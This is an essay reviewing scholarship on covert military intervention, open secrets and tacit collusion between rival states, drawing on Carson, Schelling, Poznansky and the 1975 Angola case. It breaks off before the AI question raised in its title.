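# Open secrets in war: how states signal through covert military action, and whether an AI leader could do the same

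## What is an open secret between enemies?

For two years of the Korean War (1950–53), Soviet pilots fought American pilots over North Korea, and both governments knew it and kept quiet.

In a covert intervention, a state joins a foreign war, or sends weapons and men to one side, and hides or denies its part. The rival government finds out, usually through its intelligence services, and then quite often tells nobody. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson traced this pattern from the First World War to the American occupation of Iraq, and called the rival's silence collusion. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of the book, points out that Carson mostly uses the word to mean tacit cooperation, in which the two sides never meet or agree on anything.

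In tacit collusion, the government that stays quiet must keep its own evidence private and must deny or decline to comment on accusations made by a newspaper or a third party. A government that publishes its evidence, or confirms what others have alleged, has chosen exposure instead.

### Hidden sponsors and hidden operations

"Covert" is a narrower word than "secret". Carson uses it for activity that a government runs while concealing its own role and avoiding any admission of it. In a clandestine operation, the operation itself is hidden. A spy who photographs a document and puts it back has acted clandestinely, and if all goes well, nobody finds out. Sending unmarked rifles is covert aid, because the people under fire know that somebody sent them but the markings don't show who. Some operations are both covert and clandestine, and some change character. The American raid that killed Osama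 bin Laden in 2011 was clandestine while it lasted, but President Obama claimed it on television within hours.

Military operations are hard to hide, so the sponsor's identity is usually all that can be concealed, and even that tends to come out. Carson observes that it is difficult to supply military aid for months or years without at least partial exposure, and that major powers spend heavily on intelligence. They may miss many details of the aid and still work out who is behind it.

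The usual methods are weapons that seem to come from somewhere else, and soldiers who go as "volunteers" or "military advisers". These methods overlap. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, which Goddard (2020) introduced, the political scientist Dan Reiter places "volunteers" on a scale. The huge regular Chinese army that fought in Korea under that label is at one end. Germany's moderate-sized force in the Spanish Civil War, which Berlin made a real effort to hide, is in the middle. The Americans of the Lincoln Battalion, who went to Spain without their government's approval, are at the other end. So there is sometimes no good yes-or-no answer to whether an intervention was covert.

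### Knowing and acknowledging

An open secret is an act that is widely known but that the responsible government does not officially acknowledge. Carson's examples include Israel's nuclear arsenal, American drone strikes in Pakistan, and the "little green men", Russian soldiers without insignia, in Ukraine. The Soviet government did not acknowledge its pilots either, but they were an open secret in a narrower sense, because the enemies knew about them and almost no one else did.

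An admission matters even after the facts are out, partly for legal reasons. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit cannot serve as evidence of state practice, so they cannot help form customary international law or show how that state interprets its treaties. There are also political consequences, since a government that has confirmed an attack must then explain what it intends to do about it. Reiter is not sure that this covers everything. He compares the public denial to a wink, and thinks it belongs with a broader human habit of not mentioning what everyone can see. His complaint that Carson's book leaves this habit largely unexplored seems fair.

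### Who is in the audience

Carson defines secrecy as intentional concealment from one or more audiences, and an intervening government has at least five to consider. The rival government will decide how to respond on the battlefield, and its public may press it to hit back. Winter-Levy describes German records in which Nazi officials adjusted their covert part in the Spanish Civil War to avoid emboldening hawkish opinion in Britain and France. The home public may want more or less war than its leaders do. Allies may worry that the fighting will reach them. Third states will draw their own conclusions, which may matter a good deal to the government. In E-International Relations' interview *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson said American leaders kept quiet about Israel's nuclear programme because they feared publicity would prompt other states to start their own.

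Carson sorts these audiences using two terms from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. The frontstage is what the audience sees, and the backstage is what only the performers see. In war, the publics are the audience and the rival governments are the performers. Carson calls the adversary "a co-star", who has access to the backstage that voters usually lack.

Covert action is less tidy in practice than the metaphor suggests, and Carson himself says in his reply in the Goddard roundtable that covert does not mean uniformly and perfectly secret. A president can brief a congressional committee behind closed doors on a covert retaliation, partly to show its more hawkish members that something is being done. Not everyone agrees, either, that voters are the audience that matters. *The Sound of Silence*, a dissertation on negotiations over American military bases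 abroad, contends that third states are often the main targets of official secrecy. Negotiations between partners are very different from wars, so this does not refute Carson, but it is a reason to ask in each case whom a government was hiding from.

Two questions separate the acts that matter here from ordinary war and ordinary surprise.

| | The sponsor has acknowledged the act | The sponsor has not acknowledged it |
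|---|---|---|
| The rival government knows | American air strikes on North Vietnam, August 1964 | Soviet pilots in Korea, 1950–53 |
| The rival government does not know | No real case, since a public admission reaches the rival too | China's main force entering Korea, autumn 1950 |

President Johnson announced the 1964 strikes on television while they were still under way. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), the economist Thomas Schelling judged that the enemy was still the most important audience. A government can address its rival publicly as well as privately.

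China at first hid its entry into the Korean War from the enemy, which is the familiar kind of military secrecy. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* reports that the Americans looked for large numbers of troops south of the Yalu River, air-raid preparations in Beijing and economic mobilization, and failed to find them. They had noticed only some token forces of "volunteers". *The United States and the Causes of War* (Ellis, 2026) records that the offensive that followed in November caught American leaders off guard. After that, Washington knew about the Chinese army, but Beijing still called its soldiers volunteers. An act can therefore move from one cell to another when a rival detects it or its sponsor admits it. From here on, the subject is the top right cell, which contains acts that are known but unacknowledged, and how acts enter and leave it.

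### The vocabulary of limited war

In a limited war, the participants restrict where they fight, which weapons they use or who takes part, although they could go further. Schelling meant wars in which each side feels deterred by the force the other still holds in reserve, not wars that stay small because one side does not care enough. A limited war can still be intense, and Schelling judged the density of fire in Korea comparable with that of the world wars. Yet the United States did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons, and its enemies left alone the American bases in Japan and the vital area around the port of Pusan.

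Escalation is growth of a conflict in violence, territory or participants. Carson's theory concerns large-scale escalation. According to the Goddard roundtable, he defines this as a war that has spread across a region or further, or that features direct, large-scale and publicly acknowledged combat among major powers. Because the combat must be publicly acknowledged, even a very large secret air war between superpowers would not count unless it also spread. This makes the claim that secrecy prevents escalation partly true by definition. Evidence can settle only whether secrecy kept the fighting from spreading or growing.

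Hawks are people who press a government to use more force, and doves are people who press it to use less. Earlier research on secrecy mostly described democratic leaders hiding their wars from doves. Carson is more interested in leaders who hide events from hawks, both at home and on the other side. Both accounts can be right. John Schuessler, another contributor to the roundtable, suggests that leaders may use secrecy first to bring a reluctant public into a war, and then to restrain a belligerent public once the war has begun.

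Resolve is a state's willingness to accept losses and risks to protect an interest. Nobody can observe it directly, and governments have reason to exaggerate it, so words alone are poor evidence. A costly signal is better evidence because it is an act that a state without the claimed intention would find too expensive or risky. Military mobilization is the standard example. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace* (2004) distinguishes two of its effects. Mobilization sinks costs, because the government pays for it whatever happens afterwards. It also ties the government's hands, because the mobilized forces improve its chances in a war and so make fighting more attractive relative to backing down. China's warnings in 1950 appeared to Washington to do neither. They came as propaganda in state-controlled media and as somewhat contradictory messages through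 a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. China did intend to fight, but Washington could hardly tell its warnings from a bluff.

### How enemies bargain without talking

Limits on a war require some kind of agreement, but governments at war have trouble negotiating one because they distrust each other and either may fear that an offer to talk will look like weakness. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980) explains how they can reach one anyway, through what he called tacit bargaining.

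Schelling starts with people who want the same thing. A man and his wife lose each other in a department store, with no plan for where to meet. Each tries to think of a place so obvious that the other will be sure it is obvious to both of them. Such a place is a focal point. Schelling tried puzzles like this on a sample he described as unscientific. A majority said they would go to the information booth at Grand Central Station if they had to meet someone in New York City without agreeing on a place. Virtually all of them picked noon when they also had to choose the time.

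Next he set the players' interests against each other. Two commanders each want as much of a map as they can get, but they must send out their troops without communicating, and both lose if the lines they choose overlap or leave a sizeable gap. A majority on each side drew the line exactly along the river. The 15 people who tried something else drew 14 different lines. Even a player who dislikes the river chooses it, because there is no way to propose another line.

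One of Schelling's conclusions about war is that a limit reached without talking has to differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree gives nobody a place to stop. "No gas", the rule that held between the armies of the Second World War, needs no explaining, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. Similarly, no limit on the size or targets of atomic weapons in Korea would have been as clear as not using them at all. American help to the French in Indochina stopped at equipment, and sending no men is a recognisable policy in a way that sending a few is not. Geography also helped to limit the war in Korea, which had water on most sides, a river along the main northern border, and the thirty-eighth parallel as an obvious line for a stalemate.

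He also concludes that the participants may have to accept a limit that suits one of them badly, because once they break it they cannot be sure of finding another in time.

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that "communication is by deed rather than by word". Each side conveys its offer through the pattern of what it does and refrains from doing, and the other side answers in the same way. The only enforcement is the prospect of retaliation or of a general collapse of restraint. The two sides bargain over both the outcome of the war and the manner of fighting it. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011) distinguishes this bargaining from coercion, because each state wants a result it can get only if the other side, to some degree, cooperates voluntarily.

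The puzzles establish that people can coordinate without speaking, and that they do it by looking for conspicuous breaks. But we cannot learn much about governments at war from a few dozen people marking maps, and Schelling did not pretend otherwise. He thought the bare facts that the Korean War stayed limited and that gas stayed out of the Second World War were more persuasive on the possibility of limits than all his reasoning.

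The adversary has to see a deed for it to carry an offer, but the argument does not require the public to see it, so a covert intervention can carry one too. Schelling mentions that some people at the time believed regular Soviet and American troops shooting at each other would by itself mean general war. He found it hard to see how believing this could make it true, though he took the belief as a sign of how symbolic such thresholds are. Soviet and American pilots had already fought each other over Korea by then, and general war had not followed. Neither government had admitted this. An admission is the sort of conspicuous break that Schelling describes, because a government has either made one or not.

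### Why the practice grew after 1918

European states used pirates as a deniable force in the early modern period. But Carson dates the modern practice to the First World War, mainly because that war made leaders fear escalation. They had watched a regional war turn into a general one, and they understood how miscalculation and hawkish publics had contributed. They wanted ways to compete without setting off the same process again.

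The other reason is that aircraft and submarines made it easier to use force anonymously. An army that crosses a frontier is hard to disown, but an aircraft can carry any markings, and few people on the ground see the pilot. A submarine can attack without being seen. During the Spanish Civil War (1936–39), Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union all intervened covertly.

Carson also argues that leaders got better at this from war to war, and that this helps explain why the great powers avoided a third world war. This claim is much harder to establish, because the usual explanations for that outcome are nuclear weapons, the spread of democracy and the division of the world between two superpowers, and historians cannot observe a Cold War without them. Winter-Levy, who admires the book, suspects that Carson is too optimistic about how well states learn from experience.

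## Why hide an intervention that the enemy will detect?

Covert intervention is an inefficient way to fight. Abram Shulsky, who reviewed Carson's book for the *Naval War College Review*, notes that the intervener may have to send fewer men and different weapons, that its supply lines get more complicated, and that it gives up the credit it would earn by openly standing by an ally. Carson finds that other major powers almost always detect such interventions, so the government must be accepting these drawbacks for something other than surprise.

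Carson argues that hiding an intervention keeps the war smaller, even when the enemy detects it. He first made the argument in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article on the Korean War, and extended it to other wars in *Secret Wars*.

### How a small war grows

The theory assumes that the great powers badly want to avoid a regional or world war but could end up in one anyway. Carson describes two ways this could happen.

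One reason is pressure from hawks. Suppose Soviet pilots shoot down American bombers and Moscow announces it. The president may be willing to accept the loss, but senators and journalists will want to know how he will hit back. If he does, the Soviet leaders face the same pressure. Carson thinks dictators feel it too, from the elites around them if not from voters.

The other is misreading, which can make a war grow even without hawks. Enemies tend to assume the worst about each other. A government that sends pilots to save an ally from collapse may want nothing more than that, but its rival can't be sure and may prepare to defend against a wider attack. To the first government, those preparations then look like the rival is planning an attack of its own.

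Covertness keeps the hawks from learning about an intervention that would anger them. Carson and Poznansky (2016), in *The Logic for (Shoddy) U.S. Covert Action in Syria*, point out that this rarely depends on fooling the other government, since its spies or the press usually tip it off. Covertness works because that government's leaders can let the intervention, and any clash between the two sides' forces, pass without a public humiliation.

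A deniable war is also easier to leave, because a president who has never admitted to arming a rebel group can stop without explaining why. An open war needs a public justification, which leaders repeat until they find it hard to abandon. Carson and Poznansky's example is the domino theory, the claim that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow.

Covertness works as a message that guards against misreading. The rival's intelligence services see both the intervention and the trouble the intervener took to hide it. A government that wanted a wider war would have little reason to accept all the drawbacks on Shulsky's list, so the rival can infer that this one wants to keep the war limited. Whether the same act can also show resolve is a harder question. In his reply in the Goddard roundtable, Carson says that during the clashes between Iran and the United States in 2019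 and 2020, observers could take a covert response to a provocation as a wish to calm things down, and an overt one as an invitation to a bigger fight.

These two mechanisms need different conditions. An intervention that every newspaper has reported offers little protection from hawks, because that protection requires the public not to know. It works even if the rival government knows nothing either. The message requires the rival to know, but Carson says it can get through whatever the public mood. The theory therefore works best when governments know about an intervention but their publics don't.

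### Saving face

Carson borrows Erving Goffman's ideas about social encounters as well as his terms "frontstage" and "backstage". As Winter-Levy summarises him, Goffman thought that people in any encounter play parts that suit the occasion, and practise "information control" by hiding whatever does not fit. They also protect one another's parts. Dinner guests who overhear their hosts quarrelling in the kitchen will usually go on talking about the food, because mentioning the quarrel would spoil the evening for everybody. Goffman called such efforts face-work, and wrote of a "general conspiracy to save face so that social situations can also be saved". He thought that even rivals take part, because they want to keep their contest within rules they both understand.

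In Carson's version, the social situation is a limited war. The public sees a local conflict in which the great powers play only modest roles. A Soviet pilot shooting at an American one contradicts that impression, so both governments keep him backstage.

For Schelling, a limit is a conspicuous line, and a state that crosses it may not find another place to stop in time. Carson argues that adversaries can preserve a limit even after crossing it, provided that they cross it out of public view. American and Soviet airmen fought each other in Korea for two years, but the limit on open combat between their countries held.

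The analogy is useful mainly as a source of hypotheses. Dinner guests have little to gain by mentioning the quarrel, but a government with proof that its enemy is lying could win a propaganda victory by revealing it. Its silence must therefore have a reason other than good manners, possibly fear of a larger war.

### Three choices

The theory makes predictions about three decisions.

Carson expects a government to intervene covertly when the danger of escalation is severe. Jessica Weeks, another political scientist in the roundtable, picks out two of his markers of severity: that the intervention could bring great powers into direct combat, and that it would carry the war into new territory. The same government can therefore intervene openly and covertly in one war, as President Johnson did when he fought openly in South and North Vietnam and covertly in Laos.

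A government that detects a rival's covert intervention has to decide whether to expose it. The usual theory of bargaining between enemies, which Carson associates with the political scientist James Fearon, gives it good reasons to do so, because exposure would publicize the rival's weaknesses and speed up countermeasures. In his interview with E-International Relations, Carson replies that exposure also gives hawks more influence, reduces the government's control over the war, and signals to the rival that the government cares little about keeping the war limited. He therefore expects silence when both sides fear escalation, especially if nobody else has revealed the intervention, since there is less point in keeping a secret that a third country has already published.

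Finally, Carson expects the intervener to keep denying the intervention even after it has been publicly reported. By then secrecy has mostly stopped protecting the intervener from hawks, but the intervener can still signal its commitment to a limited war by denying its role. The rival can still decline to confirm the story.

Carson acknowledges that collusion makes intervention safer and so may encourage more of it. A government has less reason to stay out if it trusts its enemy to keep quiet.

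He also restricts the theory to sustained covert campaigns in limited wars that could plausibly grow into larger geopolitical conflicts. He thinks other motives explain the secrecy of American drone strikes in Yemen, isolated commando raids in Pakistan and the transfer of terrorism suspects.

### Surprise, doves and the law

Militaries have long used secrecy to surprise the enemy. When that is the purpose, the secret must be kept from the enemy, and it loses most of its value once the attack begins or the enemy finds out. China's hidden entry into the Korean War is a good example. Surprise can also explain some interventions that resemble the ones Carson describes because, as Shulsky notes, a small covert force may put an adversary off its guard before a larger one arrives. But surprise does not explain why a state would keep denying an intervention when the enemy is already shooting at its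 forces.

Leaders who are more willing to fight than their voters have a different reason to hide an intervention. Carson and Poznansky cite President Ford and Henry Kissinger, who secretly sent arms to Angolan rebels in 1975, when Congress and the public were hostile to military involvement abroad after Vietnam. If this explanation is right, secrecy should be most common where leaders answer to doves, and it should matter less when the public wants to fight. The rival would also have a motive to expose the intervention, since doves would then turn against the government that had deceived them. If the rival stays quiet, the need to evade doves cannot fully explain the secrecy.

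Carson's co-author on Syria, the political scientist Michael Poznansky, offers a legal explanation. The United Nations Charter forbids states to intervene in one another's affairs, with exceptions such as self-defence and Security Council authorisation. *In the Shadow of International Law* (Poznansky, 2020) argues that governments trying to overthrow a foreign regime act covertly when they can't find an exception, and may act openly when they can. The United States helped write these rules and lectures other countries about them, so breaking them openly would make it look hypocritical, and other states might lose faith in the order it leads.

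*Our covert regime change wars* (2021), Responsible Statecraft's review of Poznansky's book, sets out the main evidence. The United States acted covertly against the governments of Cuba in 1961 and Chile in 1970–73, but openly in the Dominican Republic and Grenada. In the two open cases, it could claim first to be rescuing American citizens and then to be supporting regional organisations. Before the Bay of Pigs landing, Kennedy scaled the operation back to make it harder to trace to the United States, although this made failure more likely. Poznansky chose Latin America because the United States is least constrained there. If legal appearances mattered even in that region, they probably mattered elsewhere.

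The 2003 invasion of Iraq does not fit Poznansky's theory, as he acknowledges, because the Bush administration invaded openly without Security Council authorisation. Carson's logic accounts for this more easily, since no great power was likely to fight for Saddam Hussein. But Carson's theory is about joining wars that are already under way, and the invasion started one, so Iraq does not really support his theory either.

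The law also gives governments a reason to keep denying what everyone knows. An act they refuse to admit does not help to form customary law, so by denying it they avoid claiming a right that others could dispute or copy. *Publicity in International Law Making* takes the strict view that this holds even when the act is publicly known.

Denial still affects the law, though. *Black Holes and Open Secrets* (Perina, 2015), written by a lawyer then at the US State Department, examines the legal effects of secrecy. It opens with an imagined strike in East Africa for which no government takes responsibility (the passage is reprinted in Just Security's *The costs of covertness (international law edition)*). Other states cannot tell whether to protest, or whether the attacker has an undisclosed legal theory that would permit strikes on their own territory. The attacker has to wonder whether someone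 will cite the strike as a precedent anyway. *The Intelligence Community as a Normative Actor* (Duroy) goes further and argues that when intelligence agencies offer no legal justification at all, other states may come to regard the rules as less binding. Denial is therefore probably better at preserving a rule's wording than respect for the rule.

| Explanation | When a government should act covertly | What a rival gains by exposing it | Should denial continue after exposure? |
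|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting escalation (Carson) | When open involvement could widen the war | A propaganda victory, at the risk of a larger war | Yes, to show restraint |
| Surprise | Before an attack | Help in preparing its defences | No, except to hide further plans |
| Evading doves | When leaders want more war than voters do | Trouble for the intervener at home | Only while some voters might believe it |
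| Avoiding an open breach of law (Poznansky) | When no legal exception is available | A charge of hypocrisy | Yes, to avoid claiming a right to intervene |

Poznansky's and Carson's explanations are easiest to tell apart in cases where they make different predictions. If a government has a good legal excuse but fears a wider war, Poznansky's explanation allows open intervention, while Carson's favours secrecy. If it has no legal excuse and no great power is likely to respond with force, the predictions are reversed.

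Syria comes close to such a test. From 2013 the CIA armed and trained rebels against Bashar al-Assad's government in a programme called Timber Sycamore. Carson and Poznansky think both explanations apply. They note that the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons in 2013 might have given the United States a pretext for a more open role, but President Obama instead made a deal with Russia to remove the weapons. Responsible Statecraft doubts that the law mattered much, and attributes the administration's caution to memories of Iraq and fear of escalation with Russia and Iran. That seems the better explanation, but Syria is weak evidence for any theory of secrecy because the programme was never very secret.

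Carson does not claim that escalation explains all secrecy in war. He compares secrecy to a Swiss army knife and says a leader may hide civilian deaths from doves one day and a foreign sponsor's role from hawks the next. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an intervention that seems to have been hidden from doves does not count against it.

The rival's silence remains the best evidence for Carson's explanation, since the other explanations for secrecy (surprise, doves and law) all give the rival reasons to expose the intervention. But Shulsky suggests other motives for staying silent. A government may not want to complain about an intervention if it will then do little about it, because that would show weakness. It may also worry that news of a clash with a great power would frighten its own doves and turn them against the war. In both cases it would behave just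 as Carson predicts, so only records of what its leaders said to each other could show its actual motive.

### Ruinous for everyone, yet hard to avoid

John Schuessler sees a tension in Carson's starting assumptions. In Carson's theory, a large war would be so destructive that every major power wants to avoid it, but also so hard to avoid that they plan their interventions around the danger. If such a war would be ruinous for everyone, Schuessler asks, why do hawks have so much influence, and why do enemies struggle to convince each other that they want limits?

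Carson answers the charge of contradiction fairly well. He replies that governments can escalate without meaning to, because a series of retaliations can end in a war that nobody would have chosen, even if each one is a reasonable answer to the last. In his reply to Weeks, he also says that the people who call for retaliation may care less about avoiding a large war than the leaders do. A senator who wants revenge for a lost aircraft can make a world war more likely without wanting one.

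Schuessler's own explanation is that the stakes in these wars were moderate. The great powers cared enough to intervene but could tolerate losing, so they were willing to accept the handicaps of secrecy. When the stakes are high enough, losing may be worse than escalation, and then a government has no reason to accept those handicaps. He concludes that the theory would not apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.

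Carson does not answer this part of the argument in the roundtable, and it seriously limits his theory. The theory covers wars that involve major powers and have stayed local, and wars over vital interests are less likely to stay local. So the cases that fit his definition may be mostly ones in which governments gave up fairly little by holding back. If so, we can learn little from them about whether secrecy could restrain governments with more to lose. The two sides in a Taiwan crisis might conceal early incidents from their publics while they looked for a way out, but the history of proxy wars gives no strong reason to expect it.

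### Why hawks put up with apparent inaction

Carson assumes that domestic opinion in these wars leans towards firmness. If so, Weeks points out, a president who intervenes secretly looks as if he is doing nothing, and his opponents will call him weak. If the secret leaks, voters may be angry that he evaded the usual checks on his power, even if they approve of the intervention. A dictator has less to worry about because the insiders he depends on know what he is doing.

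She also notes that Carson's book has few cases of democracies intervening only covertly. The United States usually combined covert operations with open ones, which let the president look tough. The only significant exception she finds is American aid to the Afghan rebels from 1980, and she thinks the public was too weary of war at the time to push for more.

Carson concedes that appearing to do nothing is a real drawback of hiding an intervention, and that he did not develop the point at length. He agrees that it may explain why leaders combine open and covert intervention, using the open part to show that they are responding and keeping the riskier part hidden. Leaks can also help, he adds, since press coverage of the aid to Afghanistan reassured American hawks. He guesses that a regional or world war would usually be bad even for leaders who care more about keeping office than about the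 national interest.

Leaks create a difficulty, because the newspapers that reassure hawks at home also reach hawks on the other side. Carson accepts that press coverage makes escalation harder to control, though he thinks some control survives. In Syria, the audience at home seems to have mattered more. Responsible Statecraft says that the Obama administration had to publicise its support for the rebels to placate interventionists, and The National Interest's *Making Sense of a Syrian Proxy War Gone Amok* describes aid to proxies as a way of co-opting hardliners without committing as many resources. Both accounts favour Weeks. A president cannot simply hide an intervention from hawks who have to hear about it to be satisfied.

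A leader may have other reasons to combine open and covert action. Joseph and Malis (2025), in *Cover Stories*, argue that open pressure makes covert action easier to deny, because people judge by circumstantial evidence as well as direct proof. In 1960, while the CIA was secretly organising Cuban exiles against Fidel Castro, President Eisenhower started a public confrontation with him. On their theory, the confrontation made the covert operation easier to deny. So the combination alone does not show that a leader was trying to satisfy hawks.

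Carson does not address voters who are angry about the secrecy. They may be the larger problem for a democracy, because a leader can reassure hawks by telling them about the intervention, but this would not satisfy people who object to the secrecy itself.

Weeks also questions whether the danger of a wider war causes secrecy, since leaders partly create that danger themselves. Dictators, who face fewer constraints at home, may be both more inclined to widen wars and better able to keep secrets. Danger and secrecy would then go together even if neither caused the other. Carson replies that no leader controls the danger alone, because enemies and third countries also influence it. He adds that the leaders who intervened covertly were varied, and included Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman. These examples show that dictators aren't the only leaders who intervene covertly, but Weeks's argument depends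 on whether democracies do it as readily, which the examples don't establish.

She also observes that Carson explains a state's silence partly by the silence of other states, which leaves open why they are all silent. He does not reply to this. The prediction is still useful to a government deciding whether to keep a particular secret, but it can't explain how the collusion began.

### Why a denial matters when nobody believes it

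Dan Reiter suggests a more practical alternative, that the military task may determine whether an intervention is covert. The Soviet Union could keep its role in Vietnam small and hidden because North Vietnam was holding its own. In October 1950, American forces were approaching China's border, and China's ally had already lost its country. No force small enough to hide could have driven the Americans out of Korea, so China sent an enormous one and accepted the risk of American attacks on its own territory.

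This is a hard case for a theory in which greater danger leads to greater secrecy, because the danger was about as great as it could be. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Poznansky has since argued that leaders accept much more risk to prevent a loss, such as the fall of a friendly regime, than to make a gain, such as the overthrow of a hostile one. This psychological explanation would also fit China's case, because China was trying to prevent a loss.

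Carson agrees that some missions need more troops than anyone can hide, but he answers that a government can still refuse to acknowledge them, as Beijing did by calling its army "volunteers". This answer relies heavily on a word that nobody in Washington believed, and Reiter asks why such words have any effect.

Part of the answer, as already argued, is that an admission would oblige the rival to respond in public and would amount to a claim that the intervention was lawful. Shulsky adds that a covert intervener has staked less of its reputation on winning, so it can settle for a poor result without looking weak. None of these benefits depends on anybody believing the denial. Schuessler noticed something similar in his research on how American presidents took their country to war. He doubts that well-informed politicians believed Franklin Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson or George W. Bush when they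 said that war was being forced on them, and suspects that many went along with a convenient fiction.

It is less clear why "volunteers" became the accepted fiction. Schelling's idea of focal points suggests one possibility. Governments had used the label in Spain in the 1930s, and real volunteers had gone there too, so by 1950 it may have been a recognisable way of joining a war without declaring one. That would explain the convention's survival better than its origin, and would not explain how large an army of "volunteers" can become before the other side stops accepting the fiction. In Korea the United States fought the Chinese army openly and on a huge scale, but did not attack China itself. Carson does not explain how much the label contributed to that restraint. He agrees with Reiter that the psychology needs more work, and suggests adapting social psychologists' experiments on Goffman's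 ideas to test how officials and the public react to acts that a government admits and acts that it denies.

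## How can a secret intervention show resolve?

Governments bluff, so an enemy needs a reason to believe their threats. For several decades, the most popular view in political science has been that making a threat in public makes it more believable. A president who threatens a rival on television and then backs down looks weak to voters and may lose office. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. A bluffing leader has more to fear from it than one who means to carry out the threat, so a public threat is evidence of resolve. A private threat is much weaker evidence, since the leader can drop it without anyone at home finding out. In a summary of the debate, the political scientist Eric Min traces this view to Schelling and to James Fearon's theory of audience costs. He notes that some researchers have recently disputed it, arguing that private signals can put a reputation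 at risk just as public ones do.

A covert intervention gives up that publicity, partly, if Carson is right, so that the government can leave without explaining itself. Such an act could show restraint, but it is much less clear why Moscow should see resolve in a commitment that Washington has designed to be easy to abandon.

Publicity may matter less than the theory of audience costs implies, though. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, digitized more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 and used machine learning to relate Soviet statements and actions to the White House's judgements of Soviet resolve. Actions affected those judgements more than statements did, and private statements affected them more than public ones, which were noisier. The study covers only one crisis, and only the American view of it. But if actions do show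 resolve better than statements, does an action still show resolve when the government responsible denies it?

### What a covert act has to get across

Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) argue in *Covert Communication* that a secret intervention can show resolve if it meets two conditions. They start from episodes such as Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia, in which a leader seems to have used a hidden act to coerce an enemy. The act must be intelligible, meaning that the other side notices it and understands its basic message, and credible, meaning that the other side has reason to believe that message.

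To explain how covert signals can be understood, they point to two audiences that tend to observe covert action even when the public does not. The local ally receives the weapons, and the strategic adversary has spies and clients who are under fire. They also think that governments share a "basic communicative grammar" for covert activity, so a rival knows roughly what it means when a state starts or enlarges a programme.

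Adrian Hänni, a historian of intelligence who summarised this research for Centrum Balticum, adds that a covert act can be aimed at members of the service that commits it. The KGB killed defectors partly to warn its own officers. As an example of a message to rivals, he cites Israel's poisoning of the Palestinian militant Wadi Haddad in 1978. The Mossad's counterterrorism chief later explained that stories of Haddad's suffering would reach other militants and frighten them into mistakes. But a killing is unusually easy to interpret. A crate of rifles could be a promise, a test or a way to dispose of old stock, and the recipient's enemies may never see it. They may have to infer the support from events on the battlefield, as the observers do in Joseph and Malis's model.

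In the Carson and Yarhi-Milo framework, a secret intervention can credibly show resolve for three reasons. The government spends money and commits equipment that it cannot get back, and it risks escalation by its rival. The leader also takes a political risk at home, and going ahead despite strong domestic opposition shows foreign observers that the leader is more willing to take risks than the opposition is.

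This last source differs from an audience cost. Voters impose an audience cost on a leader who backs down, which gives the leader a reason to keep going. In the covert case, voters punish the leader for having acted at all. That risk shows how much the leader cared when the programme began, but it does nothing to keep the programme going and may help end it if the secret gets out. In the terms introduced earlier, covert action mostly sinks costs and does little to tie hands.

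### Angola, 1975

Carson and Yarhi-Milo tested their argument on Soviet and American covert aid in Angola and Afghanistan. They found that both adversaries and local partners noticed the aid and drew conclusions about resolve from it. Declassified American records on Angola document both the reasoning behind the signal and the signal's collapse.

Portugal announced in late 1974 that it would give Angola independence, and three armed movements competed to take over. *The Limits of Covert Action in an Election Year* (Robb, 2024) reconstructs the American role in that struggle. The Soviet Union and Cuba supported the Marxist MPLA, while the CIA was giving limited sums to the MPLA's two rivals, Holden Roberto's FNLA and Jonas Savimbi's UNITA. By the summer of 1975 the MPLA was winning, and Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, wanted the United States to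 do more.

Kissinger was largely concerned with what others would conclude. In the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) for 17 July, he tells President Ford that if the United States does nothing, all the movements will decide that they must accommodate the Soviet Union and China. South Vietnam had fallen that spring, and according to Robb, Kissinger told sceptical colleagues that Angola's neighbours would assume the United States had "no will". Mobutu Sese Seko, the president of neighbouring Zaire, was the local ally in a position to observe a signal, and he was demanding one. He asked for a "concrete demonstration" of American commitment and threatened to accept an MPLA victory if he didn't get it.

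Ford decided to act on 18 July. According to the White House record, he said that doing nothing would lose southern Africa and that he would not let anyone at the State Department deter him. Kissinger had three options at different prices, and in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) of the same meeting, he advised that "if this is worth doing, we should do it right". Robb puts the CIA's first budget at $6 million, rising to $25 million by August. The agency sent arms through Zaire and Zambia, and its instructions barred it from operating inside Angola.

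On the other side, Moscow supplied equipment on a large scale and Cuba supplied men. On 11 December, the CIA told the 40 Committee, the small group of officials who oversaw covert operations, that about 2,000 Cubans had flown to Guinea in Cuban aircraft and then on to Angola in Soviet ones (State Department, *Memorandum for the Record*, 11 December 1975).

Kissinger may have been wrong to treat the Cuban troops as a Soviet challenge. In Robb's chronology, South Africa launched an invasion on 22 October to help the MPLA's opponents, and Fidel Castro responded on 4 November by ordering a large intervention, which eventually involved about 40,000 Cubans. The Soviets could have made a similar mistake by treating the South African invasion as an American challenge, when American officials had decided only not to discourage it. Signals sent through proxies are generally open to such misreading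 because proxies have purposes of their own.

Angola is also a poor example of rivals keeping each other's secrets. At the 40 Committee's meeting of 8 August 1975, an official asked whether the government could publicise what the Soviets were doing. William Colby, the director of the CIA, replied that the agency was already doing so everywhere except in the United States, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1975). Kissinger openly criticised Cuba's role in a speech in Detroit on 24 November, quoted in a footnote to the State Department's *Telegram 295722*. Moscow therefore had public evidence of the American position as well as the covert aid, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

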